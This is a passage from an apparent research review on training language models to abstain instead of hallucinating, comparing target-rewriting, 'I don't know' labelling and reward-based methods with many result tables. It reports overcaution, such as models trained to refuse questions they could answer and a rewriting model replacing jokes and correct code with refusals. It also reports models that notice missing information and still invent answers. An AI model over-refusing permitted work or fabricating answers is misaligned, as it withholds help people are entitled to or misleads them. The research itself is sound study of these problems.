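| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 34.0 | 33.4 |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1 | 43.1 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 42.3 | 39.9 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2 | 76.4 |

Recall Rewrite has the highest supported share and by far the highest FActScore, but the FActScore exaggerates its lead because it counts refusals as fully supported. Recall Rewrite's 252 refusals contribute 50 points to its score, and the biographies it did write averaged about 52%. If the student trained on the original answers had refused to write about the same 252 people and changed nothing else, its FActScore would have risen from 34 to above 70.

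The supported share excludes refusals, so it rises when a student declines to write about the people it knows least about. Among the 248 of 500 people whom both students wrote about, about 49% of the ordinary student's claims were right, compared with 56% for Recall Rewrite. So roughly 12 points of the 20-point gain in the table come from declining hard cases, and 8 from writing more accurately about the same people.

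Recall Rewrite was mostly right to decline. For nine out of ten of the people whom only Recall Rewrite declined to write about, less than 40% of the ordinary student's claims were correct. When asked about Maja Jager, a Danish archer, the ordinary student described an invented Swedish singer who had won a television talent show. By declining to write about these people, Recall Rewrite avoided about 5,100 false claims and lost about 1,400 true ones. In the biographies that both students wrote, it made about 1,900 fewer false claims but also about 1,100 fewer true ones, a much less favourable trade-off.

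UNIT-cut is the better choice for anyone who wants answers. It removed nearly a third of the false claims and lost almost no true ones. On WildHalu, a test covering 500 things that people ask chatbots about, half of which have no Wikipedia page, it raised the share of claims that were supported from 76.6% to 81.2% and slightly increased their number. Recall Rewrite reached 84.2% but made about a quarter fewer supported claims than the ordinary student. It declined 55 of the requests, including eight that the ordinary student answered mostly correctly. For one of those eight, about the blood clot prevention drug Lovenox, all 21 of the ordinary student's claims were correct.

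A model can refuse many requests and still give detailed answers to the rest. Alibaba's own finished version of the model declined 243 of the biographies, almost as many as Recall Rewrite, but made 6,100 supported claims in the others. It had far more training on other data, so the comparison shows only that a model of this size can do both.

### Varying only what the student knows

The methods in the table change the targets' wording and length, and the number of refusals, as well as the student's familiarity with the targets. Becker and colleagues therefore built three versions of the Recall Rewrite data with the same prompts, 302 refusals and 1,777 answers to rewrite, varying only the mix of known and unknown claims in those answers.

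| Claims known to the base model (%) | Biographies declined | Supported share, biographies (%) | WildHalu requests declined | Supported share, WildHalu (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 214 | 51.8 | 97 | 84.7 |
| 50 | 13 | 39.5 | 45 | 78.7 |
| 0 | 4 | 39.1 | 22 | 79.0 |

This is the strongest evidence that the knowledge gap itself matters, at least for this one model and dataset. The benefit of filtering also can't come from shorter targets teaching safer answers, because the targets with only known claims were the longest of the three, averaging 16.5 claims compared with 13.8 and 12.6.

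The two lower rows barely differ, but this is weak evidence that a few unknown claims do as much harm as many, because the sets were more similar than their labels suggest. To reach 50%, Becker and colleagues kept the largest selection from each answer that had equal numbers of known and unknown claims. If an answer had more known than unknown claims, they kept all the unknown claims and an equal number of known ones. The 0% version of that answer contained the same unknown claims without the known ones. The experiment therefore shows what happens when unknown claims are present or absent, but provides little evidence about how many it takes to do harm.

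All three students saw the same 302 refusals, but only the first learned to decline often. The answers in its data stated only facts it could recall, and the refusals were for prompts where the base model had lacked more of the facts than usual, so the data fitted the rule "answer if you can recall it, otherwise decline." In the other two sets, the student saw 1,777 answers that stated facts it could not recall, alongside the 302 refusals, so failing to recall something predicted a confident statement far more often than a refusal. As in the birth-year example, the student would then decline at most about 15% of the time, and almost never if it always wrote the most probable opening.

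This result fits the argument that training on unknown facts teaches a student to guess. Damage to stored facts would not explain it, because a student that had lost some knowledge should decline more often, not less. The result also suggests that refusals in a training set help little when other targets contradict them. Kang and colleagues found something similar when they used "I don't know" as the target for random questions.

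Consistent targets alone are not enough. When Becker and colleagues cut the refusals in the full Recall Rewrite data from 302 to 100, the student declined only 66 biographies, and the share of its claims that were supported fell from 56.2% to 43.9%, slightly below UNIT-cut's. Most of Recall Rewrite's advantage over the simpler UNIT-cut therefore depends on the extra refusals. With 100 refusals still in the data, stricter tests of knowledge raised the share to between 49% and 50%.

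### Why FLAME worked in one study and not the other

Lin and colleagues found that self-written targets raised accuracy on biographies by about 5 points. Becker and colleagues used prompts from the same source but found no gain, and a slight rise in false claims. The most obvious difference between the studies is the student model. Lin's student, Llama 2 70B, has about 17 times as many parameters as Becker's, Qwen3-4B, so it probably knows far more and was trained on fewer falsehoods when it wrote its own targets.

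Evidence Rewrite partly tests this explanation by removing the false claims from self-written answers. It raised the supported share from FLAME's 34.0% to 37.8% without the step that first expands the answer, and to 42.3% with it. Falsehoods in the targets therefore seem to be part of the problem. FLAME also discards anything in the human answer that the base model knew but did not write, whereas Recall Rewrite keeps it.

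The studies differed in other ways too. Lin and colleagues used ten self-written answers per prompt, a different classifier to identify factual prompts, and a different system for checking the biographies. Nobody has run FLAME on small and large students under the same conditions, so student size remains a likely but untested explanation.

### Whether later training makes the difference disappear

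OLMo 3 allows a partial test of whether training after SFT erases the effect of the targets, because its developers published the 7-billion-parameter model at each stage. After SFT, they used preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Becker and colleagues compared these versions with two students they trained from the same base model on OASST1, a much smaller dataset.

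| Version of OLMo 3 7B | Biographies declined | Supported claims, biographies | Supported share, biographies (%) | Supported share, WildHalu (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official, after SFT | 9 | 4,638 | 30.7 | 77.9 |
| Official, after preference training | 200 | 5,230 | 45.7 | 76.6 |
| Official, after reinforcement learning | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8 | 78.5 |
| OASST1, original answers | 3 | 5,347 | 37.3 | 77.9 |
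| OASST1, Recall Rewrite | 120 | 3,730 | 47.3 | 82.7 |

On biographies, the later stages helped more than Recall Rewrite, giving the final official model a higher share of supported claims and over a thousand more of them. On WildHalu the later stages hardly helped, and Recall Rewrite was ahead by 4 points. So further training can teach a model to decline questions about obscure people without any change to its SFT targets, but it left errors on other subjects that better targets reduced. Nobody has put a student trained on Recall Rewrite data through the later stages, so it is unknown whether the two gains add up.

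Using a larger amount of ordinary SFT data did not help. When Qwen3-4B was trained on Tülu 3, a much larger public collection, 34.4% of the claims in its biographies were supported, slightly less than for the student trained on OASST1.

### What the rewriting costs

Processing OASST1 with Recall Rewrite cost $43.98 in OpenAI fees, or about 1.3 cents per answer, plus the computing time for Qwen to write nearly 400,000 short answers. At that rate, a set the size of the one used for PRISM would cost about $3,400. A company can afford that, but it would have to repeat the work for every new base model, since each one lacks different facts. OASST1 answers are also fairly simple, and Becker and colleagues expect good questions to be harder to write for answers that combine many facts with reasoning.

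The student's other abilities suffered little. It averaged 68.9 on four tests, which covered coding, mathematics, following instructions and common misconceptions, compared with 69.8 for the student trained on the original answers. It lost points on following instructions because it declined 30 of the 541 prompts, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing. On the rest, it did as well as the other student.

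The fine-tuned model had learned to refuse from GPT-5 mini, which had replaced the answers to prompts such as "Tell me a funny joke!" with refusals. Seven of the 302 refusals replaced answers from which the test had removed no claims. Another 107 replaced answers that had lost at most a quarter of their factual claims, and many of these were computer code. In one case the volunteer had written a correct program for generating a number sequence, and the base model knew 15 of the 16 facts behind it, but GPT-5 mini judged the remaining information insufficient and refused. GPT-5 mini also mistakenly changed working code in an answer about Rust because the base model had failed a question about one of the language's features. In a reply to a song lyric, it deleted the song's name but kept a question about "the song".

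These errors complicate the method's aim. Recall Rewrite removes facts that only a better-informed author could supply, but it relies on another better-informed model to determine what counts as a fact, whether the student has recalled it and when to give up. The student then learns to copy those decisions. Becker and colleagues suggest trying several rewriting models, or having people audit the results, to separate the effects of matching answers to the student's knowledge from the effects of the rewriting model's habits.

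## Whether a model can be taught by example to say it does not know

Recall Rewrite removes the facts a student model lacks from an answer, and replaces the answer with a refusal only when too little is left. A more direct approach keeps the question and changes the target to "I don't know" whenever the student cannot answer correctly. Goldberg expected this to be hard because the people writing the examples cannot see which facts the model has learned. They can teach it to decline a type of question, such as questions about people, but it will then also decline those it could answer well. Researchers working on the problem therefore test the student before writing the targets. Kang and colleagues' random-label control supports this order, since abstention targets taught selective abstention only when they were assigned to questions the student could not answer.

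### The recipe, worked on four questions

Most versions follow the same steps.

1. Ask the student each training question several times and record the share of right answers, $p$.
2. Choose a threshold $\tau$. If $p \ge \tau$, the target is a right answer, often one the student gave itself.
3. If $p < \tau$, the target is "I don't know" or an answer with a warning attached.
4. Fine-tune on these targets with the ordinary SFT loss.

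The table applies this to the four questions that illustrated SLiCK, with invented counts of right answers. The last two rows assume the student learns its targets perfectly and is then asked each question ten more times. If it never abstained, it would give 17 right answers and 23 false ones.

| Question | Right in ten tries | Target at $\tau = 0.1$ | Target at $\tau = 0.5$ | Target at $\tau = 1$ |
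| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who founded Science of Mind? | 10 | Ernest Holmes | Ernest Holmes | Ernest Holmes |
| What is the capital of Toledo District? | 6 | Punta Gorda | Punta Gorda | I don't know |
| What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 1 | Journalist | I don't know | I don't know |
| Where is Benedict located? | 0 | I don't know | I don't know | I don't know |
| False answers remaining | | 13 | 4 | 0 |
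| Right answers lost | | 0 | 1 | 7 |

Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 prevents nine false answers and costs one right one. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 prevents four and costs six. Each time the student declines a question, it gives up $p$ right answers on average and avoids $1-p$ false ones. If one false answer does as much harm as $c$ right answers do good, declining pays when

$$p < \frac{c}{1+c}$$

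A threshold of 0.5 therefore suits someone who gives equal weight to gaining a right answer and avoiding a false one, and 0.9 suits someone who would give up nine right answers to avoid one false one. At a threshold of 1, no number of right answers makes up for a false one.

### What abstention cost in the first studies

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, asked the base model each question once and took a wrong answer to mean that it did not know. In their main version, the student still learns the true answer, followed by "I am sure" or "I am unsure". The student can then warn the reader, but it is still trained on the unknown facts, so any damage from learning them remains. Another version replaces the answer to each failed question with a phrase such as "It is not known". LLaMA 13B, trained this way on questions about facts such as people's citizenship and birthplace, correctly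 answered 87% of the questions it attempted. A student trained on the true answer to every question got 67% right.

Gekhman and colleagues tried the same replacement on a training set that was half Known and half Unknown, but changed only the targets for questions that the base model had missed in all 170 attempts. Accuracy on the questions the fine-tuned model did answer rose from 43% to 62%.

Accuracy on the questions the student answered doesn't account for the questions it declined but could have answered. The next table, calculated from the published percentages, includes every question.

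| Per 100 test questions | Right, true targets | False, true targets | Right, with abstention | False, with abstention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 13B, question types seen in training | 66.5 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 5.7 |
| LLaMA 13B, new question types | 41.8 | 58.2 | 23.0 | 7.2 |
| PaLM 2-S, early stopping | 43.0 | 57.0 | 36.3 | 22.4 |
| PaLM 2-S, after 50 passes | 38.8 | 61.2 | 34.4 | 21.2 |

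On familiar question types, Zhang and colleagues' student lost about one right answer for every false one it avoided. Gekhman and colleagues' student avoided five false answers for each right one it lost when training stopped early, and nine after long training. The models and questions differ, but the labelling rules probably explain much of the gap. A model that is right 60% of the time fails a single attempt 40% of the time, so labelling by a single attempt mislabels many facts that the model answers correctly only some of the time.

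Relabelling also limited the damage from long training. Between early stopping and 50 passes over the training data, the ordinary student lost about 4 right answers per hundred questions, and the relabelled student lost about 2. The relabelled student's accuracy on the questions it chose to answer stayed at 61.8%, because it mostly abstained on questions it no longer got right instead of giving false answers.

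### Labels that training makes out of date

On Zhang and colleagues' familiar question types, LLaMA 13B answered 42% of questions correctly before any fine-tuning and 67% after ordinary fine-tuning. Some of that gain may be better guessing, because a model soon learns during fine-tuning which countries and languages are common answers. Much of it is probably knowledge that the base model had but did not produce in the expected form. The abstention labels came from the base model, so they taught the fine-tuned model to decline many questions that the training would have enabled it to answer.

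The usual scoring can hide this drawback. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) defines a known question as one that the initial model answers correctly, then scores the trained model on answering known questions and declining the others. The trained model therefore gets full credit for declining a question it has learned to answer during training. *KARL* (2026) raises a related objection to supervised abstention in general, which is that the labels are fixed before training and fit only one model.

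### Lenient and strict thresholds

*Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) measures separately the two errors that a threshold trades off, which are answering a question the model doesn't know and declining one it does. Of the questions that the model failed before training and still doesn't get right, the prudence score is the share it now declines. The over-conservativeness score is the share it now declines of the questions it used to get right. A model that never abstains scores zero on both.

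The researchers trained LLaMA2-Chat 13B, a model Meta had already fine-tuned for conversation, on 8,000 TriviaQA questions. Half were questions the model had answered correctly. The researchers sampled ten answers to each question and counted it as known if at least one was right, a threshold of 0.1.

| Training | Prudence (%) | Over-conservativeness (%) | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
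| None | 0 | 0 | 73.7 |
| None, but the prompt permits abstention | 33.8 | 12.5 | 64.7 |
| True answers to every question | 0 | 0 | 71.5 |
| "I don't know" if no sampled answer was right | 47.7 | 9.9 | 71.3 |
| The same, with known answers worded by confidence | 58.9 | 10.7 | 73.3 |
| All ten samples, with "I don't know" in place of wrong ones | 67.7 | 15.9 | 68.9 |

In the version worded by confidence, the target answer might begin "I'm really not sure about this, but" or "I'm absolutely certain that", depending on how many of the ten samples were right. The model trained on these answers declined more unknown questions than the one trained on the plain version, and lost almost no accuracy. Grading the known answers by confidence seems to have made the student better at distinguishing questions it can answer from those it can't.

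The averaging formula may explain why the version in the last row abstained most. If three of a question's ten samples are right, seven of its ten targets are "I don't know", and the student that best fits them abstains 70% of the time. Yang and colleagues tested the model with greedy decoding, so it would abstain whenever that was its most probable response. Its effective threshold for answering was therefore near 0.5, compared with 0.1 for the others.

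Yang and colleagues also found evidence that training a model on answers it doesn't know can do harm. They had the model write 1,000 easy questions and kept only those it could answer. After training on the true answer to every TriviaQA question, the model got 87.7% of these easy questions right. When "I don't know" replaced the answers it lacked, it got 95.9%. Both versions trained for only two passes over the data, and their targets differed only on the TriviaQA questions the model couldn't answer. But the true answers to those questions were short phrases from the dataset, while the answers to the known questions were in the model's own words, so the mix of styles may explain part of the gap.

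Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Llama 2 7B Chat on about 79,000 TriviaQA questions. They used the strictest possible threshold, counting a question as known only if all ten sampled answers were right. By that standard, 45% of the test questions were known. After training, the model answered 28.6% of all test questions correctly and only 6% incorrectly. It declined to answer the remaining 65%, including more than two-fifths of the known ones.

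Even this understates the over-refusal, because a refusal counts as correct even when the student gets the question right nine times in ten. Yang and colleagues measured the same model's accuracy on TriviaQA at 69% without training, and at 68% after training with the lenient threshold and graded wording. The two projects differed in grading, amount of training and mix of questions, so the threshold cannot explain the whole gap between 68% and 29%. Still, the gap suggests that a low error rate is not enough to judge an abstaining model by, since the model may be refusing questions it could answer.

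Cheng and colleagues also trained one student on the data from all ten thresholds, with an instruction before each question stating how confident the student should be to answer it. A developer could then choose a cautious or a bold setting without retraining. At the cautious setting, this student's results were close to those of the student trained only on data from the strict threshold.

### Whether the student has a signal to learn from

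A student can learn from examples to say it does not know only if something inside it differs between the questions it can answer and those it can't. Kang and colleagues' students evidently had such a signal. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando and colleagues found directions in the internal representations of Google's Gemma 2 models that respond to names the model recognises, and others that respond to names it does not. Pushing the chat model along an "unknown" direction made it decline questions about familiar subjects, while pushing it along a "known" direction made it invent details about unfamiliar ones. They had found these directions using the base model, so fine-tuning for chat appears to have connected abstention to a signal that already existed.

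Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Features that lead the model to decline are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but declines to name a sport for Michael Batkin, an invented person. The mechanism can also fail. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Recognising his name had apparently suppressed the default even though the model lacked the fact it needed to answer.

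Whether a model recognizes a person is thus only a coarse guide to which questions about them it can answer correctly. Recognition should separate celebrities from strangers quite well, but it should be a poor way to separate facts the model can give about a celebrity, such as their profession, from those it can't, such as their mother's birthplace. Biographies of moderately well-known people present this second difficulty.

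A model may have stored a fact but be unable to recall it readily, like the facts Calderon and colleagues measured. If a fact is labelled unknown whenever the model fails to answer a question about it, these stored facts are labelled unknown too. The model is then trained to decline questions it might have answered if they had been worded differently or if it had reasoned first.

Meta's procedure for Llama 3 may be exposed to this problem. Gekhman and colleagues cite Llama 3 as a model whose developers matched fine-tuning examples to its pre-training knowledge. According to Meta's report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), developers took passages from the pre-training data, had the model write factual questions about them, and sampled its answers. The model then judged those answers against the passage. Where the answers were consistently informative and wrong, the developers trained the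 model to refuse. The questions all concerned text of a kind the model had trained on, so in some cases it had probably learned the answer but failed to recall it.

Consistency is a tempting substitute for correctness, because measuring it requires no reference answers. In one variant, Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and computed their entropy,

$$u = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the share of samples giving answer $j$. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0, and ten different ones have an entropy of ln 10, or 2.3. They labelled the more uncertain half of the questions "unsure", and the resulting students usually ranked their right answers above their wrong ones better than students with the original labels. But entropy cannot detect a consistent error. Qwen3-4B-Base's unvarying wrong figure for dark matter would earn an entropy of 0 and the label "sure".

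### Copying another model's "I don't know"

Goldberg warns that a student model may copy refusals to questions it could have answered. This would matter little if models mostly lacked the same facts, and there is some overlap. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer their training questions repeatedly, and its answers varied more on the questions LLaMA 13B had failed than on those LLaMA had got right (average entropy 0.74 against 0.44). A student might therefore learn which questions are obscure, and do reasonably well even if the labels reflect what some other model or person knows.

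Cheng and colleagues tested this by training Llama 2 7B Chat on labels based on the failures of two other chat models of about the same size. The table gives percentages of all test questions, and "known" means known to Llama before training.

| Model whose failures set the labels | Right answers | False answers | Declined, known | Declined, unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B Chat (the student) | 28.6 | 6.0 | 19.2 | 46.2 |
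| Mistral 7B Instruct | 18.4 | 3.3 | 27.7 | 50.7 |
| Baichuan2 7B Chat | 8.9 | 1.7 | 36.4 | 53.1 |

With Baichuan's labels, the student lost more than two-thirds of its right answers. Cheng and colleagues point out that the label sets borrowed from other models contained more "I don't know" targets, which would make any student decline more often. But the student's accuracy on the questions it did answer was similar with all three sets of labels, at 83% with its own, 85% with Mistral's and 84% with Baichuan's. If the student had only become stricter, it would have declined its least certain questions first, and its accuracy on the rest should have risen. The additional abstentions seem to have fallen on questions it would mostly have got right, as Goldberg's argument predicts. This is only a partial test, because Cheng and colleagues graded by string matching, which agrees with human graders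 only about 90% of the time and may hide a real improvement.

Neither of the other models that Cheng and colleagues used was stronger than the student. A stronger teacher would decline too rarely for the student instead of too often.

Copied refusals are less of a problem when the reason for declining is in the question. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter Qwen student that learned from answers written by DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, before a stage of reinforcement learning. Its evaluation includes questions with false premises and mathematics problems with missing information. No model can solve a problem that omits a necessary number, so the teacher's refusal is also right for the student, whereas a teacher's ignorance of someone's birth year is no reason for the student to decline.

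### New topics and new wording

Learning to say "I don't know" on one set of short factual questions carries over fairly well to others. After training on TriviaQA, Cheng and colleagues' student declined 98% of questions about invented entities, which no model could know about. Before training, the model already declined 92% when the prompt told it to admit ignorance, so it already had most of that ability. Yang and colleagues used a harder test, asking who wrote scientific papers published in 2023, too late for the model to have seen them. The student trained on plain "I don't know" labels declined 34% of these questions, and the one trained on answers with confidence wording declined 80%.

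Zhang and colleagues tested models on questions with no answer, such as the lifespan of an invented animal called the Leogoteo. After abstention training, LLaMA 13B declined 98% of them. However, a model that declined every question it was ever asked would score 100% on this test, so the results for ordinary fine-tuning on true answers are more informative. That fine-tuning lowered abstention in the 3-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, as expected from the argument about guessing, but raised it from 2% to 21% in the 7-billion-parameter model.

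Changing the format did more harm than changing the topic. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, Yang and colleagues' student with confidence wording declined to answer under 3% of the questions it could not answer, and the student trained on all ten samples declined under 10%. Adding 284 MMLU questions to the 8,000 from TriviaQA raised the latter rate to 79%, but that student also declined 45% of the questions it had previously got right, and its accuracy fell from 50% to 34%. Zhang and colleagues' smallest student also declined too often, refusing 94% of MMLU questions and doing no better than chance on the rest.

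Whether a model says it does not know can also depend on the wording of the prompt. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained on prompts half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When researchers removed the instruction from the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. It had learned to follow the instruction rather than to be cautious in general. Prompts can also cause too much abstention. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) finds that adding an "Unknown" option can make models abstain on problems they are able to solve.

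### Changes to the recipe since 2025

Later work still questions the student model but tries to avoid an all-or-nothing label. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) builds the training set from the model's internal beliefs to reduce both excessive refusals and hallucinations. The earlier methods it reviews include training the model to shift probability to a dedicated "rejection" token when it is uncertain, and using "sure" and "unsure" labels much like those in *R-Tuning*.

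*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) leaves "I don't know" out of the training targets. It adds small LoRA matrices to the model and a single output layer that gives a confidence score, partly because earlier research had found that full fine-tuning for honesty could make a model's answers worse. A developer can set the confidence threshold for refusing after training, and change it if users complain about too many refusals or errors.

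Systems that look up documents need different labels, since a question that the model cannot answer from memory may become easy with the right document. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) therefore decides whether each training target should be an answer or a refusal based on both what the model knows and what the retrieved documents contain.

Abstention training also interacts with training to refuse dangerous requests. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares training models on the two in either order. Models that learned the safety refusals first lost a good deal of general ability and answered fewer factual questions correctly. The reverse order preserved both general ability and factual accuracy. An abstention method that works on a base model may therefore behave differently on one that has already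 learned to refuse for other reasons.

### Reasoning models that notice a gap and answer anyway

The largest test of whether models decline questions they should not answer is AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues published in 2025. It combines 20 datasets of such questions, including ones with false premises, missing context or no known answer. They found that fine-tuning models for reasoning lowered abstention by 24% on average. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites that result alongside earlier evidence that abstention training transfers poorly between subjects. Most questions in AbstentionBench either have a problem visible in the prompt or have an answer that nobody knows, so the benchmark provides little evidence about whether a model abstains when it has failed to learn a known fact.

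*AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) examines how reasoning models fail on questions that leave out needed information. One problem asks for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call but gives the rate only for the time after the sixteenth minute. Qwen3-4B often writes in its reasoning that the first rate is missing, then assumes one and gives a price. When its reasoning explicitly identified a missing premise, the model still made up an answer more than 40% of the time.

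Their remedy is a form of on-policy self-distillation. The teacher is a frozen copy of the student, prompted to answer if the question is answerable and to abstain if it is not. The student's prompt omits this instruction. The student attempts the payphone problem 32 times in each of ten training steps, with no other training data. The table compares the result with two alternatives on 744 test questions about mathematics, history and science.

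| Qwen3-4B | Unanswerable, declined (%) | Answerable, right (%) | Answerable, declined (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 47.0 | 90.6 | 0.0 |
| Untrained, with the instruction in the prompt | 74.8 | 90.3 | 0.6 |
| Distilled on 1,120 mixed problems | 76.7 | 90.0 | 0.9 |
| Distilled on the payphone problem | 86.1 | 87.1 | 3.2 |

When Li and Gu restored the missing rate and trained on the now solvable problem, abstention did not improve, so the benefit depended on the missing information. The choice of example also mattered, since two complicated problems on which the teacher and student barely disagreed gave no real benefit. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, did better with the instruction in its prompt than with the training.

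The only privileged information this teacher has is permission to abstain. The student can detect a missing rate without the teacher's help, so the method satisfies Robert and Qader's rule. Li and Gu's probes suggest that the training didn't change the model's ability to detect missing premises, only what it did after detecting them.

The same method would be harder to apply to remembered facts, because an instructed copy is much worse at identifying which questions it can answer from memory. When told it could abstain, LLaMA2-Chat 13B declined only a third of the TriviaQA questions it could not answer. The 7-billion-parameter version declined 62% of them, but also 37% of those it had been answering correctly. A student trained to copy either model would learn the same mistakes.

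## Whether rewards teach abstention better than examples

Someone has to write "I don't know" targets before training, but training changes what the student can answer, so the targets can become outdated. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem. The student answers a question, a grader scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader needs the right answer, but nobody has to find out beforehand whether the student knows it. Schulman and Goldberg both favoured rewards over targets because a reward can reinforce a right answer only after the student has produced it.

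A lucky guess earns the reward too, so what the student learns depends on the scores for false answers and for abstaining.

### The confidence at which answering pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a false answer loses $c$. A student that is right with probability $p$ earns $p - c(1-p)$ points on average by answering. That is better than abstaining when $p > c/(1+c)$, the same threshold that applies when a developer labels questions "I don't know". The developer has to estimate $p$ for every question to write those labels, but not to give rewards, because the student's own successes and failures reflect $p$.

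Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $c$ points, and abstaining scores 0. If $c = 3$, answering has a positive expected score only above 75% confidence. The expected score is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 for a student that is 90% sure and 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 for one that is 50% sure. For a student choosing among ten equally likely birth years, it is 0.1 − 2.7 = −2.6, so the student should abstain. If $c = 0$, any guess with a chance of being right has a positive expected score. Kalai and colleagues object to this right-or-wrong scoring and would set the penalty according to the confidence a developer wants, such as a penalty of 9 for 90% confidence.

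Developers can also change the score for abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1, a false answer loses $c$ and abstaining earns $a$, answering has the higher expected score when the probability of being correct, $p$, is greater than $(a+c)/(1+c)$. *TIAR* (2026) describes a method in which the user states a risk level $t$ between 0 and 1, and abstaining earns $2t-1$. When $c = 1$, the threshold equals $t$.

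Kang and colleagues tested two reward rules on Llama 2 7B with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Both gave +2 for a right answer and −3 for a false one, but the first gave −3 for abstaining and the second gave 0. A random guess at a four-option question averages 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75, so guessing scores better than abstaining under the first rule and worse under the second. As questions became less familiar, the model trained with the first rule increasingly guessed at random, while the other increasingly abstained. Both still favoured the right answer on familiar questions.

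### Long answers and reward models that lack the facts

A paragraph can contain many true claims and one false one, so a single grade for the whole paragraph is a poor guide. If a student is 95% sure of each of 18 independent claims, it has only a 40% chance of getting them all right. If one error makes the whole answer false and the penalty for a false answer is 1, the student should say nothing. Kang and colleagues instead gave +2 for each true claim and −3 for each false one, so a claim is worth including if the student is more than 60% confident in it.

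Checking claims with FActScore was too slow and expensive to do throughout reinforcement learning, so a reward model, a second network trained to predict the score, took its place. But a reward model can also lack the relevant facts, and then it guesses. In tests on short questions, its predicted scores for unfamiliar answers drifted towards the scores of the unfamiliar examples in its training data. If those examples were mostly true, it learned to give high scores to any unfamiliar answer.

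Kang and colleagues built a "conservative" reward model, which gives low scores to unfamiliar claims, because they expected scores that were too high to do more harm than scores that were too low. A high score for a false claim trains the student to write more claims like it, whereas a low score for a true claim leads it to leave out a correct detail.

1. They had Llama 2 7B, the base model for both the student and the reward model, write biographies and plot summaries.
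2. FActScore checked the claims. Where Llama lacked the facts, its answers were mostly false and scored low.
3. They trained the reward model on these answers and scores. Because it shared Llama's gaps, the subjects it knew least about came with low scores.

A standard reward model learned from GPT-3.5's answers to the same prompts, and those answers contained true claims that Llama could not recognise. It greatly overestimated the scores of answers about unfamiliar subjects, but the conservative reward model did not. The share of true claims in biographies was 47% after SFT, 53% after reinforcement learning with the standard reward model and 64% with the conservative one. For plots the figures were 45%, 54% and 80%. The student trained with the conservative model wrote at least as many true claims as the SFT student, so it did not gain accuracy simply by writing less. When asked about *Sam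 and Friends*, it no longer invented a yellow dog and described the work as a series of short films featuring puppets, which was correct except for "short films".

### Preference pairs

Some earlier work on factuality trained models on pairs of better and worse answers, usually through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. In 2023 Katherine Tian and colleagues made such pairs by ranking a model's own answers by factual accuracy. According to Becker and colleagues, Tian's team found that checking claims against references worked better than relying on the model's confidence. FLAME's second stage also used preference pairs chosen for factuality. Cheng and colleagues used pairs to teach a model when to answer "I don't know".

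A fixed set of preference pairs goes out of date, much as labels do. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *TruthRL*, testing Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of factual questions with retrieved documents. They scored the model by its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of false ones. It scored −16.4 before training and −10.1 after DPO on the fixed pairs. Rebuilding the pairs from the model's latest answers raised the score to 12.6 after three rounds, but it fell to −2.0 after a fourth. Reinforcement learning, which grades fresh answers throughout training, reached 25.6.

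### Rewards against labelled examples

*TruthRL* gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a false answer. It uses GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, the answers sampled for the same question. Training therefore makes abstaining more likely when a group contains only false answers and abstentions, and less likely when it also contains enough right answers to lift the average above zero.

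The next table covers the same model and question sets without retrieved documents, so the students had to answer from memory. The figures are percentages of all questions, averaged over the four sets.

| Training | Right | False | Declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| SFT on true answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0 |
| SFT with "I don't know" for unknown questions | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 |
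| The same, with the student's own reasoning as targets | 31.7 | 56.8 | 11.5 |
| Reward that scores abstaining as a false answer | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 |
| Reward of +1, 0 or −1 | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

The student trained on short answers and "I don't know" labels declined about as often as the one trained with three-level rewards. But it got 11 percentage points fewer right and 13 more wrong, so it was much worse at choosing what to decline. Training on the labels also transferred badly to grade-school mathematics, where a student trained this way declined 91% of the problems and solved 2%. The reward-trained student declined 3% and solved 85%.

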